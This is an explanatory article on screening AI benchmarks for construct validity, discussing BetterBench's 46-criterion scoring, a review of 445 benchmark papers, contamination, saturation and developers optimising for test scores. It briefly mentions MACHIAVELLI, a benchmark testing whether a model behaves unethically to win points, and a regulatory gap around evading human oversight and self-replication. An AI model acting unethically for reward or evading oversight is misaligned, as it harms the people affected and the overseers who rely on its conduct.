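# Screening AI benchmarks for validity before adopting them: what checklists catch and what they miss

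## What a benchmark score is meant to show

An AI benchmark is a shared set of tasks and a metric for measuring and comparing models. The tasks might be exam questions, software bugs to fix, or requests that a model should refuse. The metric turns the model's answers into a score, most often the share it got right. AI labs report these scores when they release a model, researchers work to raise them, and governments have begun to rely on them in regulations. Most of these users care about the phenomenon rather than the tasks themselves. The phenomenon is the ability or property that the benchmark is meant to measure, such as truthfulness or mathematical reasoning.

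*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, describes the steps from phenomenon to claim. It uses the example of GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school mathematics word problems. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, and the task is to answer short word problems. The metric is exact match, so an answer earns credit only if it equals the reference answer. The last step is the claim, for example that one model reasons better than another.

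Each step can go wrong. Solving the problems takes reading comprehension and arithmetic as well as reasoning. GSM8K's creators saw that arithmetic mistakes could distort the result and gave their own model a calculator, but the calculator is not part of the benchmark, so scores can differ just because testers use different setups. The claim can also be broader than the tasks support. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school mathematics, but ask for more care when people read it as a measure of logical reasoning.

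Treating a benchmark score as evidence of a general ability is a newer practice than benchmarking itself. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, trace benchmarking to shared competitions in speech recognition and machine translation, which the US defence research agency DARPA sponsored in the 1980s. Those competitions tested systems on tasks close to the ones people wanted done. Claims about general vision and general language understanding came later, with ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a suite of English sentence-classification tasks. Raji and colleagues hold that no finite dataset can support such general claims. Even readers who think that goes too far can share the worry, and it still applies. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, find claims of general reasoning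 ability that rest on graduate-level exam questions.

### Construct validity and its parts

Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence for a claim about the phenomenon being measured. The term comes from psychology, where Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, defined a construct as a "postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". They wrote that a tester has to investigate construct validity whenever no outside criterion or agreed body of content fully defines the quality being measured. Truthfulness in a language model is one such quality.

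Cronbach and Meehl illustrate this kind of investigation with a hypothetical test X, whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. The correlation needs no further interpretation if the claim is only about sweat. But if someone claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, more evidence is needed to rule out other explanations, such as that X measures academic ambition. In the example, X also correlates 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale and 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aim, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation. Cronbach and Meehl called the web of relations that a theory predicts a nomological network. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) argues for the same standard in language model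 benchmarks, partly because it lets researchers say what "reasoning" means in a model without first settling whether reasoning really exists inside it.

Messick (1995) argues in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* that validity belongs to the meaning of a test's scores, not to the test itself. Raji and colleagues apply this idea to machine learning, where they take construct validity to concern how well a dataset and its metrics represent a task, given the claim a researcher wants to make. The same benchmark can be valid for a modest claim and invalid for a more ambitious one, so someone choosing a benchmark can judge its validity only once the claim is stated.

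Researchers usually divide construct validity into parts. Six of them come up in AI evaluation:

- Face validity: does the test look, at first sight, like a test of the phenomenon? Questions about gender stereotypes look like a test of social bias.
- Content validity: do the items fairly sample everything the phenomenon covers? GLUE claimed to cover language understanding, but Raji and colleagues point out that it left out pragmatics (what speakers mean beyond their literal words) and the proper handling of negation.
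- Ecological validity: do the tasks resemble those of the real setting? Writing a working query for a database is close to a programmer's job, while shopping on a mock website is a step removed from shopping.
- Predictive validity: do the scores forecast a later outcome? A coding benchmark has it if the models that score higher go on to get more of their patches accepted by the people who maintain the software.
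- Convergent validity: do the scores agree with independent measures of the same phenomenon? Two benchmarks of bias should put the same models in roughly the same order.
- Discriminant validity: do the scores differ from measures of other things? If a bias benchmark ranks models just as a reasoning test does, it may be a second reasoning test.

These parts require different evidence, which becomes available at different times. A careful reader of the items can judge the first three. Judging convergent and discriminant validity requires scores from many models on many benchmarks. Predictive validity bears most directly on whether a benchmark will prove useful, but it is the part for which a prospective user is least likely to have evidence. Cronbach and Meehl define it by an outcome measured some time after the test, so for a new benchmark the evidence mostly does not exist yet. The best substitute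 is what they called concurrent validity, a comparison with an outcome measured at the same time as the test.

Face validity, meaning that a test looks like it measures what it is supposed to, is easy to check but is weak evidence. Cronbach and Meehl noted that a column of mercury does not look like a measure of hotness, yet it turned out to be a far better one than touch. A test can also look like a good measure and be a poor one. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, including BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes. One BBQ item tells the model that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that there is not enough information to tell. A biased model might pick John, but so might a model that reasons poorly. The average rank correlation between BBQ accuracy and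 reasoning benchmarks was 0.15 higher than that between BBQ accuracy and other bias benchmarks (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). BBQ accuracy is often the only bias figure in recent commercial model releases.

The psychologists Campbell and Fiske (1959) wrote in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* that a test can be invalidated by correlating too highly with tests it should differ from. Their classic example was a 1930s test of social intelligence. Three of its subtests correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31, and tended to correlate more strongly with subtests of general mental alertness.

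They also warned that every test combines a trait with a method, so agreement between two tests means little if both use the same method. This warning applies to AI benchmarks. Desai and colleagues sorted benchmarks into three formats, which were multiple choice, free answers with exact matching, and free answers judged by another model. They found that a shared format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did (regression coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138).

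None of this shows by itself that a benchmark is invalid, but a bad correlation is a reason to read the benchmark's items. Benchmarks of refusal, bias and unsafe-content detection often had correlations near or below zero even with others of the same kind. Desai and colleagues don't conclude from this that the benchmarks were badly constructed, because such concepts may have several dimensions. They also didn't control for general ability, which raises a model's scores on nearly all benchmarks and could explain some of the overlap between BBQ and reasoning.

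### When a gain does not transfer

A gain on a benchmark transfers when it comes with an improvement on the real problem that the benchmark stands for. Raji and colleagues quote an early complaint from the machine-learning researcher Kiri Wagstaff that such gains were not transferring. She said that many of her colleagues had sought the best classifier for irises or mushrooms on standard datasets, with no visible effect on botany or mycology.

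It is harder for a benchmark's results to transfer to new models than to rank existing ones. A benchmark that ranks today's models correctly may still mislead about future models, because what raises their scores may not be what separated the earlier models. At least four things can go wrong.

The tasks may measure something other than the phenomenon, as BBQ accuracy perhaps does. Messick described two ways this can happen. A test can be too narrow and leave out part of the phenomenon, or too broad and also measure other skills. Clues in the format of the items are an example of the second, since they let a test-taker answer correctly without using the ability being tested. *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans* (2024), named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioners' body language, reports that simple features are enough to predict the answers to benchmark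 questions.

A benchmark's scoring may be wrong even when its tasks are right. Desai and colleagues found this when they compared their model rankings with those of HELM, an earlier large-scale benchmark study. The rankings had an average correlation of 0.74 on ten shared benchmarks, but only 0.25 on four others that scored free-form answers by exact match, probably because the two studies prompted the models differently and got answers in different formats. A developer could raise a model's score on such a metric by teaching it to format its answers. A correctly computed metric can also reward the wrong thing. In DecodingTrust-Fair, a fairness benchmark, a model guesses from a list of personal attributes whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, and is penalised for differences between demographic groups. A model that reflects real inequality more accurately may therefore score worse.

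Test items, or close copies of them, may have been in a model's training data, a problem called contamination. Messick describes a human equivalent, in which some pupils already know the passage in a reading test well, so their scores overstate their reading ability. GSM8K is probably contaminated. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which models did significantly worse on a new set of similar questions.

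A model may also score well because its developers optimised for the test. Raji and colleagues recount that the Chinese company Baidu cheated on ImageNet to support its marketing, but developers can optimise for a test without cheating, simply by keeping the techniques that raise the score and dropping those that do not. Something similar happened in the 1960s, on their account, when AI researchers focused on deep tree search because it won chess games, and neglected other problems and approaches. Bean and colleagues count this slow overfitting as a kind of contamination. For screening, it is better to separate it from the copying of test items into training data, because a search of that data can find copied items but cannot show that developers chose techniques by their scores.

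A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so near the ceiling that it no longer separates them, though their gains may have been real. As a working measure, Desai and colleagues normalise the gap between the top model and the median model and exclude the benchmark if the result is below 0.05. This excluded four of their 56 benchmarks.

### Who relies on benchmarks, and when to check them

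Laboratories, research communities and regulators adopt a benchmark when they start to rely on it. Developers do this when they choose which scores to report with a new model. Some of those scores are also used in advertising. In January 2021, for example, Microsoft presented a model's better-than-human result on SuperGLUE, the successor to GLUE, as a milestone toward general AI.

Research communities adopt benchmarks as targets, and sponsors sometimes fund them for that purpose. The US standards institute NIST spent more than $6.5 million between 1993 and 1998 on a face-recognition challenge to draw researchers to a technology that the Department of Defense wanted. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024), a framework for scoring the quality of benchmarks, gives two examples of government use of benchmarks, which are Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK's AI Safety Institute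 (since renamed the AI Security Institute), and Article 51 of the EU AI Act.

For a regulator, the problem may lie more in the whole set of benchmarks than in any single one. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an analysis that mapped 194,955 benchmark questions onto the EU AI Act's list of model capabilities. The tendency to hallucinate accounted for 61.6% of the relevant coverage and reliability of performance for another 31.2%. Evading human oversight, self-replication and autonomous AI development had no coverage.

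Screening means checking a benchmark before adoption, using only what one can know at that time. The case for doing it then rests mostly on common sense rather than measurement. A user who finds a flaw before adoption has lost only the hours spent looking. After adoption, there are published comparisons to withdraw and research programmes built around the score, and a rule may refer to it. Some checks are also inexpensive. Desai and colleagues spent about 1,050 hours of computing on high-end H200 chips to collect their scores, but they have released the data, and they expect that someone with a new benchmark could run it on a subset of the same models and repeat the analysis at relatively low cost. This argument leaves out the harm done by false alarms, when even a quick checklist scares people away from a benchmark whose gains did transfer.

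### A rule for judging past cases

A checklist can be tested on benchmarks whose later history is known, but a fair test uses only information that was public when the benchmark was adopted: the benchmark's paper, its items and code, the scores of models that existed then, and the research literature of the day. Hindsight otherwise makes the test too easy, because once a benchmark is known to have leaked, any missing precaution looks like a warning. Later evidence can establish that the benchmark failed and why, but not that anyone should have known at the time.

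A criterion is one item of a checklist, and a benchmark meets it, partly meets it or fails it. Each past failure then gets one of three verdicts:

- Flagged: the benchmark failed a criterion that bears on the cause of the failure.
- Flagged for another reason: it failed one or more criteria, but none of them bears on the cause.
- Missed: it failed no criterion.

The middle verdict exists because nearly every benchmark falls short on at least one criterion. If any failed criterion counted as a warning, a long enough checklist would seem to have predicted every problem.

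GSM8K shows how the verdicts work. If the failure in question is leakage, the lack of a reserve of unpublished test items counts as a flag, because it was visible at release and bears directly on leakage. GSM8K also lacked an analysis of the errors models make. That gap was just as visible but has little to do with leaked items, so on its own it would lead only to the verdict "flagged for another reason". The drop on fresh questions was discovered later, so it counts only as proof of the failure.

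The rule does not remove one bias. The checklists date from 2024 or later, and the people who wrote them knew the famous failures. Bean and colleagues even use GSM8K as their worked example. A criterion may be on a checklist because of a well-known failure, so catching that failure is weaker evidence for the checklist than catching one discovered after the checklist was published.

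## Scoring a benchmark with BetterBench

BetterBench is a checklist of 46 criteria. An assessor reads a benchmark's paper, website and code, gives it up to 15 points on each criterion, and averages the points into a design score and a usability score. Reuel and colleagues call a benchmark high-quality if it is usable, interpretable and clear about its purpose and scope. A benchmark can be all of these and still measure the wrong thing, so the scores are at most indirect evidence of construct validity. One advantage for screening is that most of the information an assessor needs is public on the day a benchmark comes out.

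### Where the 46 criteria come from

Reuel and colleagues started with the literature on benchmarks in AI and in fields such as transistor hardware, environmental quality and bioinformatics. Those fields give much of the same advice, which is to make the tasks resemble real use, publish the data and scripts, and explain what the score means. One paper on environmental quality also argues that benchmarks should never be the basis of a final decision.

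The team then interviewed more than 20 policymakers, model developers, benchmark developers, model users and AI researchers. It used the interviews to define a five-stage benchmark life cycle (design, implementation, documentation, maintenance and retirement) and list what each group wanted from a benchmark across those stages. It turned these wishes into candidate criteria and kept only those that a benchmark's developer controls and that the authors and interviewees agreed were good practice. It excluded anything that depends on context or is hard for an outsider to verify, and problems that developers cannot solve alone or that need more research.

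This filter accounts for most of the gaps in BetterBench. It includes whether a repository contains a licence, which an outsider can check in a minute, but excludes whether a model can game the test, which may take an outsider weeks to find out.

Three of the authors then scored the same benchmark independently to find criteria that people read differently, and members of all five groups commented on the draft. Retirement has no criteria, since most of the benchmarks were still in use. The other four stages divide up like this:

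| Stage | Number of criteria | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 14 | a definition of the concept, involvement of domain experts, human and random performance levels |
| Implementation | 10 | public evaluation code, a script that reproduces the published results, protection of test items against web scraping |
| Documentation | 19 | stated limitations, data sources, statistical significance, a licence |
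| Maintenance | 3 | code checked within the past year, replies to user reports, a named contact |

These counts come from the paper's appendix and add up to 46. *What Makes a Good AI Benchmark?* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024), a policy brief for Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, also gives a total of 46, but its counts of 14, 11, 19 and 3 add up to 47. The extra item is probably the reporting of statistical significance, which the brief seems to include under both documentation and implementation. The appendix lists it under documentation, while the main text of the conference version lists it under implementation, which brings that stage to 11.

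The abstract on the conference website gives a third total, 40 practices, which is the length of the blank form that the paper offers to benchmark developers. The form omits six criteria on data documentation. Two of them, on how the annotators labelled the data and how well the items represent the domain, matter for validity. The appendix is therefore the better source for a prospective user, because it includes both and has a scoring rule for every criterion.

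### How a benchmark gets its points

A benchmark earns 15 points for fully meeting a criterion, 10 for partly meeting it, 5 for mentioning the issue without dealing with it, and 0 if it does neither. Assessors leave out criteria that do not apply. The appendix spells out what these levels mean for each criterion, and some examples show how much an assessor has to look for:

| Criterion | 5 points | 10 points | 15 points |
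|---|---|---|---|
| Link from concept to task | admits that the missing description is a problem | describes the link for some tasks | describes it for all tasks |
| Input sensitivity | mentions the issue, no experiments | some reworded inputs, few details | reworded inputs, with their number and design |
| Protection against scraping | admits the risk of contamination | marker or encryption in some files | marker or encryption in all relevant files |
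| Statistical significance | mentions the need | bounds the expected variation across training runs | tests and error bounds for at least one model, or a statement that the benchmark is deterministic |
| Limitations | general remarks about AI evaluation | limits of the design or of its use | both |
| Licence | mentions one without specifying it | states it, but some conditions are missing | states it clearly |

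Input sensitivity is a model's tendency to answer differently when someone rewords a question without changing its meaning. The marker in the third row is a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that developers put in every test file. Companies that collect training data from the web can search for the string and remove the files that contain it, and outsiders can use it to check whether a model was trained on those files.

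At least two BetterBench authors scored each benchmark independently and then had to agree on every score. A third author could settle disagreements but was never needed. They used only material released by the benchmark's developers, so a damaging critique published by independent researchers does not change a benchmark's score. Anyone using the checklist has to look for such critiques separately.

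Some scoring rules also need care. On the criterion for defining the concept being tested, a benchmark gets 10 points if its paper names the concept without defining it, but only 5 if the paper also acknowledges that a definition is needed. Read literally, the rule penalises candour and gives the mark for "partly met" to a benchmark described only as measuring "reasoning". An assessor interested in construct validity would do better to treat anything short of a definition as a failure.

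The rule for statistical significance is too lenient in one case. If a benchmark gives the same result on every run, its developers can earn all 15 points by saying so. But rerunning the same questions doesn't show how much the score would change with different ones. If a model gets half the questions right on a 100-question test, that variation gives its score a standard error of about five percentage points.

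#### From points to scores

For each stage, the assessor averages the points over the criteria that apply. The design average is the design score. The usability score combines the other three stages, weighting each by its number of applicable criteria:

U = (a × I + b × D + c × M) / (a + b + c)

Here I, D and M are the average points for implementation, documentation and maintenance, and a, b and c are the numbers of criteria that apply at those three stages.

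Take an invented benchmark. Its developers have published the code and data and support models both on a user's own machine and through the online interfaces of two companies, which earns full points on four implementation criteria. They have done nothing about the other six. That makes 60 points over 10 criteria, an average of 6. Three documentation criteria do not apply, and the benchmark partly meets the remaining 16, for an average of 10. It fully meets all three maintenance criteria, for an average of 15. The usability score is then

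(10 × 6 + 16 × 10 + 3 × 15) / (10 + 16 + 3) = 265 / 29 ≈ 9.1

Without the weights, the three stage averages would give a score of 10.3. The difference matters because Reuel and colleagues regard 10 as the mark of a reasonably good benchmark. In effect, the formula averages the points across all criteria outside the design stage, so a stage with only three criteria has little influence. For the same reason, the usability score is the same whether statistical significance belongs to implementation or documentation, as long as it is counted only once.

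Leaving out criteria that do not apply is sensible for a single benchmark, but it makes comparisons less exact, because two benchmarks with the same implementation score may have been scored on different criteria. In an extreme example, BetterBench's assessment of itself marks seven of the 11 implementation items as not applicable, so its implementation score is an average over only four.

### Results for 24 benchmarks

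Reuel and colleagues scored 16 benchmarks for foundation models (the large, general-purpose models behind today's chatbots) and eight for other systems, such as game-playing agents and medical image classifiers. They prioritized widely used benchmarks, so the sample was not random.

The stage averages were 10.8 for design, 10.1 for documentation, 9.6 for maintenance and 6.2 for implementation. (The conference version differs by 0.1 on three of them.) Across all 24 benchmarks, the design score averaged 10.7 and the usability score 8.7, so a typical benchmark in the sample passed the mark of 10 for design but not for usability. Foundation-model benchmarks scored lower on implementation than the rest, at 5.5 against 7.5, but the two groups did not differ significantly in their overall design or usability scores. The summary on the BetterBench website overstates this result when it mentions significant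 differences "within and across both categories".

The most useful findings are about individual criteria. Only three of the 24 benchmarks had an easy-to-run script for replicating all the results in their own papers. Another four had one for some of the results, and 17 had none. Fourteen of the 24 reported neither repeated runs of the same model nor any other estimate of uncertainty. Without such an estimate, a user cannot tell whether a two-point lead reflects a better model or a lucky run.

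Design and usability scores were correlated, at 0.69 across all benchmarks and 0.73 for the foundation-model benchmarks alone. For the other eight, the correlation was 0.48 and not statistically significant, although the policy brief claims significance for both groups. A plausible explanation is that careful teams tend to be careful about everything. If so, users can learn something about a benchmark's developers even from dull criteria such as code comments. But a developer who knows the checklist can add comments just to gain points, so this evidence may be weaker for benchmarks built after 2024 than for those in the sample.

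#### MMLU, GPQA and five others

MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice questions from many school and university subjects, came last with a weighted average of 5.5. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions meant to be hard even with a search engine, got 11.0. Reuel and colleagues do not explain exactly which criteria went into these averages. The averages probably include design, since the policy brief gives the scores for usability alone as 5.0 and 10.9. Anthropic reported results on both benchmarks when it introduced Claude 3, and the UK institute's Inspect software includes both. Reuel and colleagues object that developers report results on such benchmarks side by side without acknowledging the difference in the benchmarks' quality.

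For most other benchmarks, the paper charts the scores without printing their values and refers readers to the website for details. The charts do show how the benchmarks rank at each stage. The table gives the positions of five benchmarks often used as evidence of safety or capability, with MMLU and GPQA for comparison. TruthfulQA has questions that many people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions, MACHIAVELLI uses text adventures to test whether a model behaves unethically to win points, and HumanEval has short programming problems.

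| Benchmark | Design | Implementation | Documentation | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 15 | 11 | 1 | 22 |
| BBQ | 9 | 21 | 14 | 10 |
| MACHIAVELLI | 7 | 15 | 15 | 3 |
| GSM8K | 22 | 14 | 17 | 23 |
| HumanEval | 4 | 18 | 9 | 19 |
| MMLU | 24 | 20 | 24 | 24 |
| GPQA | 11 | 8 | 3 | 8 |

*Position among the 24 benchmarks in the conference version's charts, where 1 is the highest score.*

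These positions are rough. Maintenance has only three criteria, each with four possible values, so there are only ten possible averages and some of the 24 benchmarks must be tied. A gap of several places may also reflect only a small difference in points.

Even so, the table shows that a benchmark's score for one stage is a poor guide to its score for another. TruthfulQA came first of all 24 for documentation and near the bottom for maintenance, while HumanEval had the fourth-best design score but one of the lower scores for implementation. Good documentation doesn't rule out flawed items either. According to *judging by the cover*, a web page from 2026, a simple classifier that never sees the questions can pick the true answer in TruthfulQA's two-choice version 68.9% of the time.

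#### Scores that depend on the date

These results don't directly show what BetterBench would have revealed at adoption. GSM8K came out in 2021 and the assessment dates from 2024, so its position near the bottom for maintenance reflects three years of upkeep that nobody could have observed at release.

A new benchmark can easily meet all three maintenance criteria. Its code is recent, its authors are reachable, and it gets full points for responding to users if nobody has reported a problem yet. Reuel and colleagues concede that a lack of reports may just mean that few people use the benchmark. New benchmarks can score lower on peer review, however, because a paper under review gets 5 points and an accepted one gets 15. The score therefore rises on acceptance even if the benchmark has not changed.

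A fair retrospective test would rescore these criteria as of the release date or leave them out. The design criteria need less adjustment because assessors can usually score them from the paper, though later revisions can change what an assessor sees. The BetterBench website also changes over time, as developers can submit new benchmarks and ask for a reassessment. Anyone citing a score from it should therefore note the date.

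### What the score does not cover

Reuel and colleagues put construct validity outside the scope of their assessment. They write that judging whether a benchmark's approach measures the intended concept would presumably require in-depth analysis by experts in the field. Several of their criteria are related to construct validity but don't establish it. A benchmark gets full points for describing how the concept translates into the task, even if the translation is poor, and full points for domain expertise if one co-author has a background in the subject. A test of moral reasoning that consisted of trivia about famous philosophers could score well on both criteria.

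The paper also gives reasons why validity is especially hard to establish for language models. A property such as factual accuracy may depend on what users ask and how they ask it, as well as on the model. Developers could in principle build a benchmark from real conversations, but the companies that have those conversations rarely share them.

BetterBench lists resistance to gaming only as something for benchmark developers to consider. Reuel and colleagues describe an ideal benchmark as one where a model developer cannot raise the score without improving the underlying ability. They do not score this because it depends on context or is hard to verify. For the same reason, they do not score whether a benchmark can reliably detect a 1% improvement, or whether its questions are fixed or change over time. These are serious omissions for a prospective user. Whether later gains will transfer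 depends heavily on how easily model developers can raise the score by other means.

Three of the scored criteria touch on gaming and contamination. They cover a canary string or encryption, a test for whether a model has trained on the benchmark, and rules for users, such as a ban on training on the test items. A canary string works only if the company building the model looks for it, and benchmark developers cannot force it to. BetterBench gives full points for writing the rules down, whether or not anyone can enforce them. No criterion requires developers to hold back unpublished items, which would protect the test even from companies that ignore the rules. BetterBench does accept private hosting of the data, so developers who keep their items off the open web lose no points.

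BetterBench does not assess saturation. Reuel and colleagues note that some benchmarks have saturated within months of release, and list this among the open problems that developers can't fully address. The closest criteria cover the metric's floor and ceiling and human performance. With these numbers and the scores of current models, a user can see how much room for improvement is left at the time of adoption, but not how quickly models will use it up.

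### Testing the equal weights

Within each stage, every criterion has the same weight. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that some criteria take more effort than others, that some contribute more to quality, and that a developer could game the assessment by meeting the easy ones. They reply that a benchmark that meets only the easy criteria is still better than one that meets none.

In BetterBench's design score, a definition of the concept is one of 14 criteria, so meeting it in full adds 15/14, or about 1.1 points. A licence, which need not be open as long as its terms are clear, is one of up to 32 criteria in the usability score, so it adds about 0.5 points there and nothing to the design score. The usual complaint that equal weights make a licence count as much as a definition is therefore only half true for these two main scores. The two do count the same in an overall average over all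 46 criteria, such as the one that MMLU's 5.5 seems to represent.

Even when the scores are kept separate, a benchmark can fail the most important design criteria and still pass. Suppose its developers do not define the concept being tested, explain how it relates to the tasks, consult experts or give guidance on interpreting the score, but fully meet the other ten design criteria. The benchmark gets 150 points out of 210, an average of 10.7 per criterion. That is above the mark for a reasonably good benchmark and equal to the mean design score of the 24 benchmarks that Reuel and colleagues assessed.

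Usability scores are even easier to raise. The invented benchmark from the worked example had 265 points over 29 criteria, for a score of 9.1. Its developers could add a status badge showing that the latest version of the code runs, and a short list of rules for users, each worth 15 points. Without changing any test items, this would raise the total to 295 and the score to 10.2, enough for the benchmark to count as reasonably good.

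The reply in BetterBench is convincing as advice to developers. Adding a badge and some rules does no harm, and people who use the benchmark will be slightly better off. But the reply doesn't help someone choosing between two benchmarks, since the one with more badges may outscore the one with better questions. It doesn't help with score thresholds either. BetterBench suggests that regulators could accept only benchmarks above a certain score as proof of compliance, which would give developers a strong reason to collect the easy points. It also warns that the assessment is not enough to establish whether a benchmark suits a particular use.

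Users can avoid most of this by ignoring the averages and reading the criteria one at a time. The website explains each score, and if a benchmark isn't listed, two people can score it using the rules in the appendix. For a claim about a phenomenon, it makes sense to start with the phenomenon's definition, its link to the tasks, the guidance on interpretation, the sensitivity to rewording and the estimate of uncertainty. A zero on any of these is worth investigating even if the average is 12, while a missing badge or incomplete code comments are mostly an inconvenience.

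## Checking the link from claim to task

BetterBench leaves construct validity to experts in the relevant field. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts in machine learning and natural language processing read 445 benchmark papers, then wrote a checklist based on the weaknesses they found. The checklist follows the steps from phenomenon to task, metric and claim, so a screener can use it to find where the case for a benchmark is weakest.

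### How the review worked

The team started with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Searching titles and abstracts for "benchmark" and either "LLM" or "language model" narrowed these to 2,189. The team then used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to screen the titles and abstracts and remove papers that did not introduce a benchmark, needed more than text and images, or were mainly about something else. That left 522 papers, of which human reviewers rejected another 77.

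To check the automated step, the team sorted 50 papers by hand. GPT-4o mini had kept eight of the nine relevant papers and wrongly included two irrelevant ones. If it missed one in nine relevant papers overall, the review is missing about 55 benchmarks, though nine papers are too few to estimate the rate well.

Each of the 445 papers had one primary reviewer, who answered a fixed list of questions (the codebook) about the phenomenon being measured, the task, the metric and the claims. One question was whether the paper explicitly defines the phenomenon. A second person standardised the answers, and the primary reviewer confirmed them. Only 46 papers, chosen at random, were reviewed independently by two people.

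#### How far the reviewers agreed

On those 46 papers, the mean kappa was 0.524. A kappa measures agreement after an allowance for luck. Bean and colleagues used the Brennan–Prediger version:

κ = (P − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

P is the share of papers on which the two reviewers gave the same answer, and k is the number of possible answers. Perfect agreement gives 1, and picking answers at random gives 0 on average. For a yes-or-no question the formula becomes 2P − 1, so two reviewers who agree on three-quarters of the papers get 0.5.

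A mean of 0.524 is therefore about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The average hides a wide range. Reviewers nearly always agreed on whether a task looked like a plausible test of the phenomenon (0.927), but barely beat chance on whether the paper defined the phenomenon at all (0.073). Several of the main findings depend on questions with low agreement:

| Finding | Share of benchmarks | Raw agreement | Kappa |
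|---|---|---|---|
| The paper defines the phenomenon | 78.2% | 53.7% | 0.073 |
| The definition is contested | 47.8% of definitions | 48.8% | 0.317 |
| The tasks are complete real-world tasks | under 10% | 31.7% | 0.146 |
| Some items come from convenience sampling | 27.0% or 39.3% | 37.8% | 0.122 |
| The authors offer evidence of validity | 53.4% | 53.7% | 0.305 |
| The paper compares models with humans | 32.4% | 80.5% | 0.610 |
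| The paper has uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% | not reported | not reported |

*Agreement is for the whole codebook question behind each finding. On sampling, reviewers could choose several answers, so raw agreement is the average overlap between their choices.*

The experts agreed on definitions 53.7% of the time. Two people who each said "yes" at random for 78% of papers would agree about 66% of the time. The sample is too small to conclude that the experts did worse than guessing, but the result gives little reason to trust one person's verdict on one paper.

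Disagreements over individual papers have less effect on a percentage calculated across 445 papers, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. This doesn't happen when a screener judges a single benchmark, so two people should answer the questions about definition, sampling and realism separately and then compare their answers, as BetterBench's assessors did. Similarly, in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (2026), a review of benchmarks for AI agents, two people labelled each of 54 papers by hand, and the team kept only the labels on which both agreed. A language model labelled the remaining papers.

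### What the reviewers found

Most papers define the phenomenon they aim to measure, but 47.8% of the definitions are contested, such as those of "harmlessness". Only about 41% of all the papers give a widely accepted definition. A contested definition limits what a reader can conclude from the score, but it is not necessarily a fault, since some important phenomena have no agreed definition.

The tasks are often far from real use. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks use complete real-world tasks, while 28.5% use only constructed ones, such as questions about what the characters in a made-up conversation believe. Exact match is the only scoring metric in 40.7% of the benchmarks, and just 16.0% use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

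About half the papers (53.4%) offer evidence that the benchmark is valid, by a generous standard that includes merely suggesting that the design captures users' intentions better. Bean and colleagues report that 31.2% compared their results with a more realistic setting, but the counts in their codebook show that most of these were benchmarks the reviewers already considered realistic. Only 23 papers, about 5%, made an actual comparison. Such comparisons bear most directly on transfer, but a screener is unlikely to find one.

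Reviewers judged benchmark authors' claims consistent with the scope of the definition in 435 cases and inconsistent in 18. Either the question was lenient, or exaggerated claims mostly come from people who use a benchmark later.

#### The two versions of the 27.0% figure

Convenience sampling means taking test items from whatever dataset is easy to get. Bean and colleagues report inconsistent figures for how many benchmarks use it. In their results section, 12.3% of benchmarks relied on it exclusively and "another 27.0%" combined it with other methods, which adds up to 39.3%. In their recommendations, they give the total as 27.0%.

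The paper's other sampling figures fit a total of 39.3% for convenience sampling better than a total of 27.0%. The paper lists four sampling methods, and 47.6% of benchmarks used exactly one. If the other 52.4% used at least two each, they account for at least 104.8 uses per 100 benchmarks. The three methods other than convenience sampling make up 83.2 of those uses, which leaves at least 21.6 for convenience sampling. Since 12.3% of benchmarks used only convenience sampling, a total of 27.0% would provide just 14.7 of these uses, while a total of 39.3% would provide 27.0. The lower total could still be right if about 3.5% of benchmarks fitted none of the four methods.

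The ambiguity has spread to later work. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, reports that 27% of the benchmarks used convenience sampling as part of their strategy, but omits the 12.3% that used nothing else. The total is 39.3%, which is best reported with the caveat that the reviewers often disagreed about sampling.

### Eight checks for a screener

The checklist has 27 items under eight recommendations. A version in the appendix adds an item about trying or suggesting ways to raise models' scores, which a screener can skip. Bean and colleagues provide an interactive version online. They want developers to publish a completed checklist with each benchmark and explain any items they skipped. A published checklist is a good place to start, but someone other than the developers still needs to verify the answers.

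#### Define the phenomenon

The paper should define the phenomenon precisely enough that two readers would agree on what falls outside it. It should also state what the benchmark leaves out, and give separate scores if the phenomenon has several components. A benchmark fails this check if it reports a score for "reasoning" without defining the term, or a single total for "agentic capabilities" that mixes recognising what a user wants with producing correctly structured output. For contested terms, Bean and colleagues suggest a negative definition, for example that repeating memorised answers is not reasoning.

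A screener can check all of this from the paper, and a theory of the phenomenon makes it easier to notice what is missing. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* recommends working out such a theory before writing any test. Its example is a theory of human cognition in which reasoning includes continuing number sequences, solving syllogisms and planning. Under that theory, a reasoning benchmark with only number sequences is too narrow. The author concedes that whether a theory of human abilities fits language models is an open question.

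#### Measure only the phenomenon

Reviewers can list what a model needs to earn credit besides the claimed ability, such as following long instructions, knowing certain facts or writing its answer in a strict format, and then see whether the developers measured or removed the effect of each. A benchmark fails this check if it marks correct answers wrong because of a missing bracket and nobody has tested how often that happens. If a second language model extracts the answers, the developers should have tested that model too.

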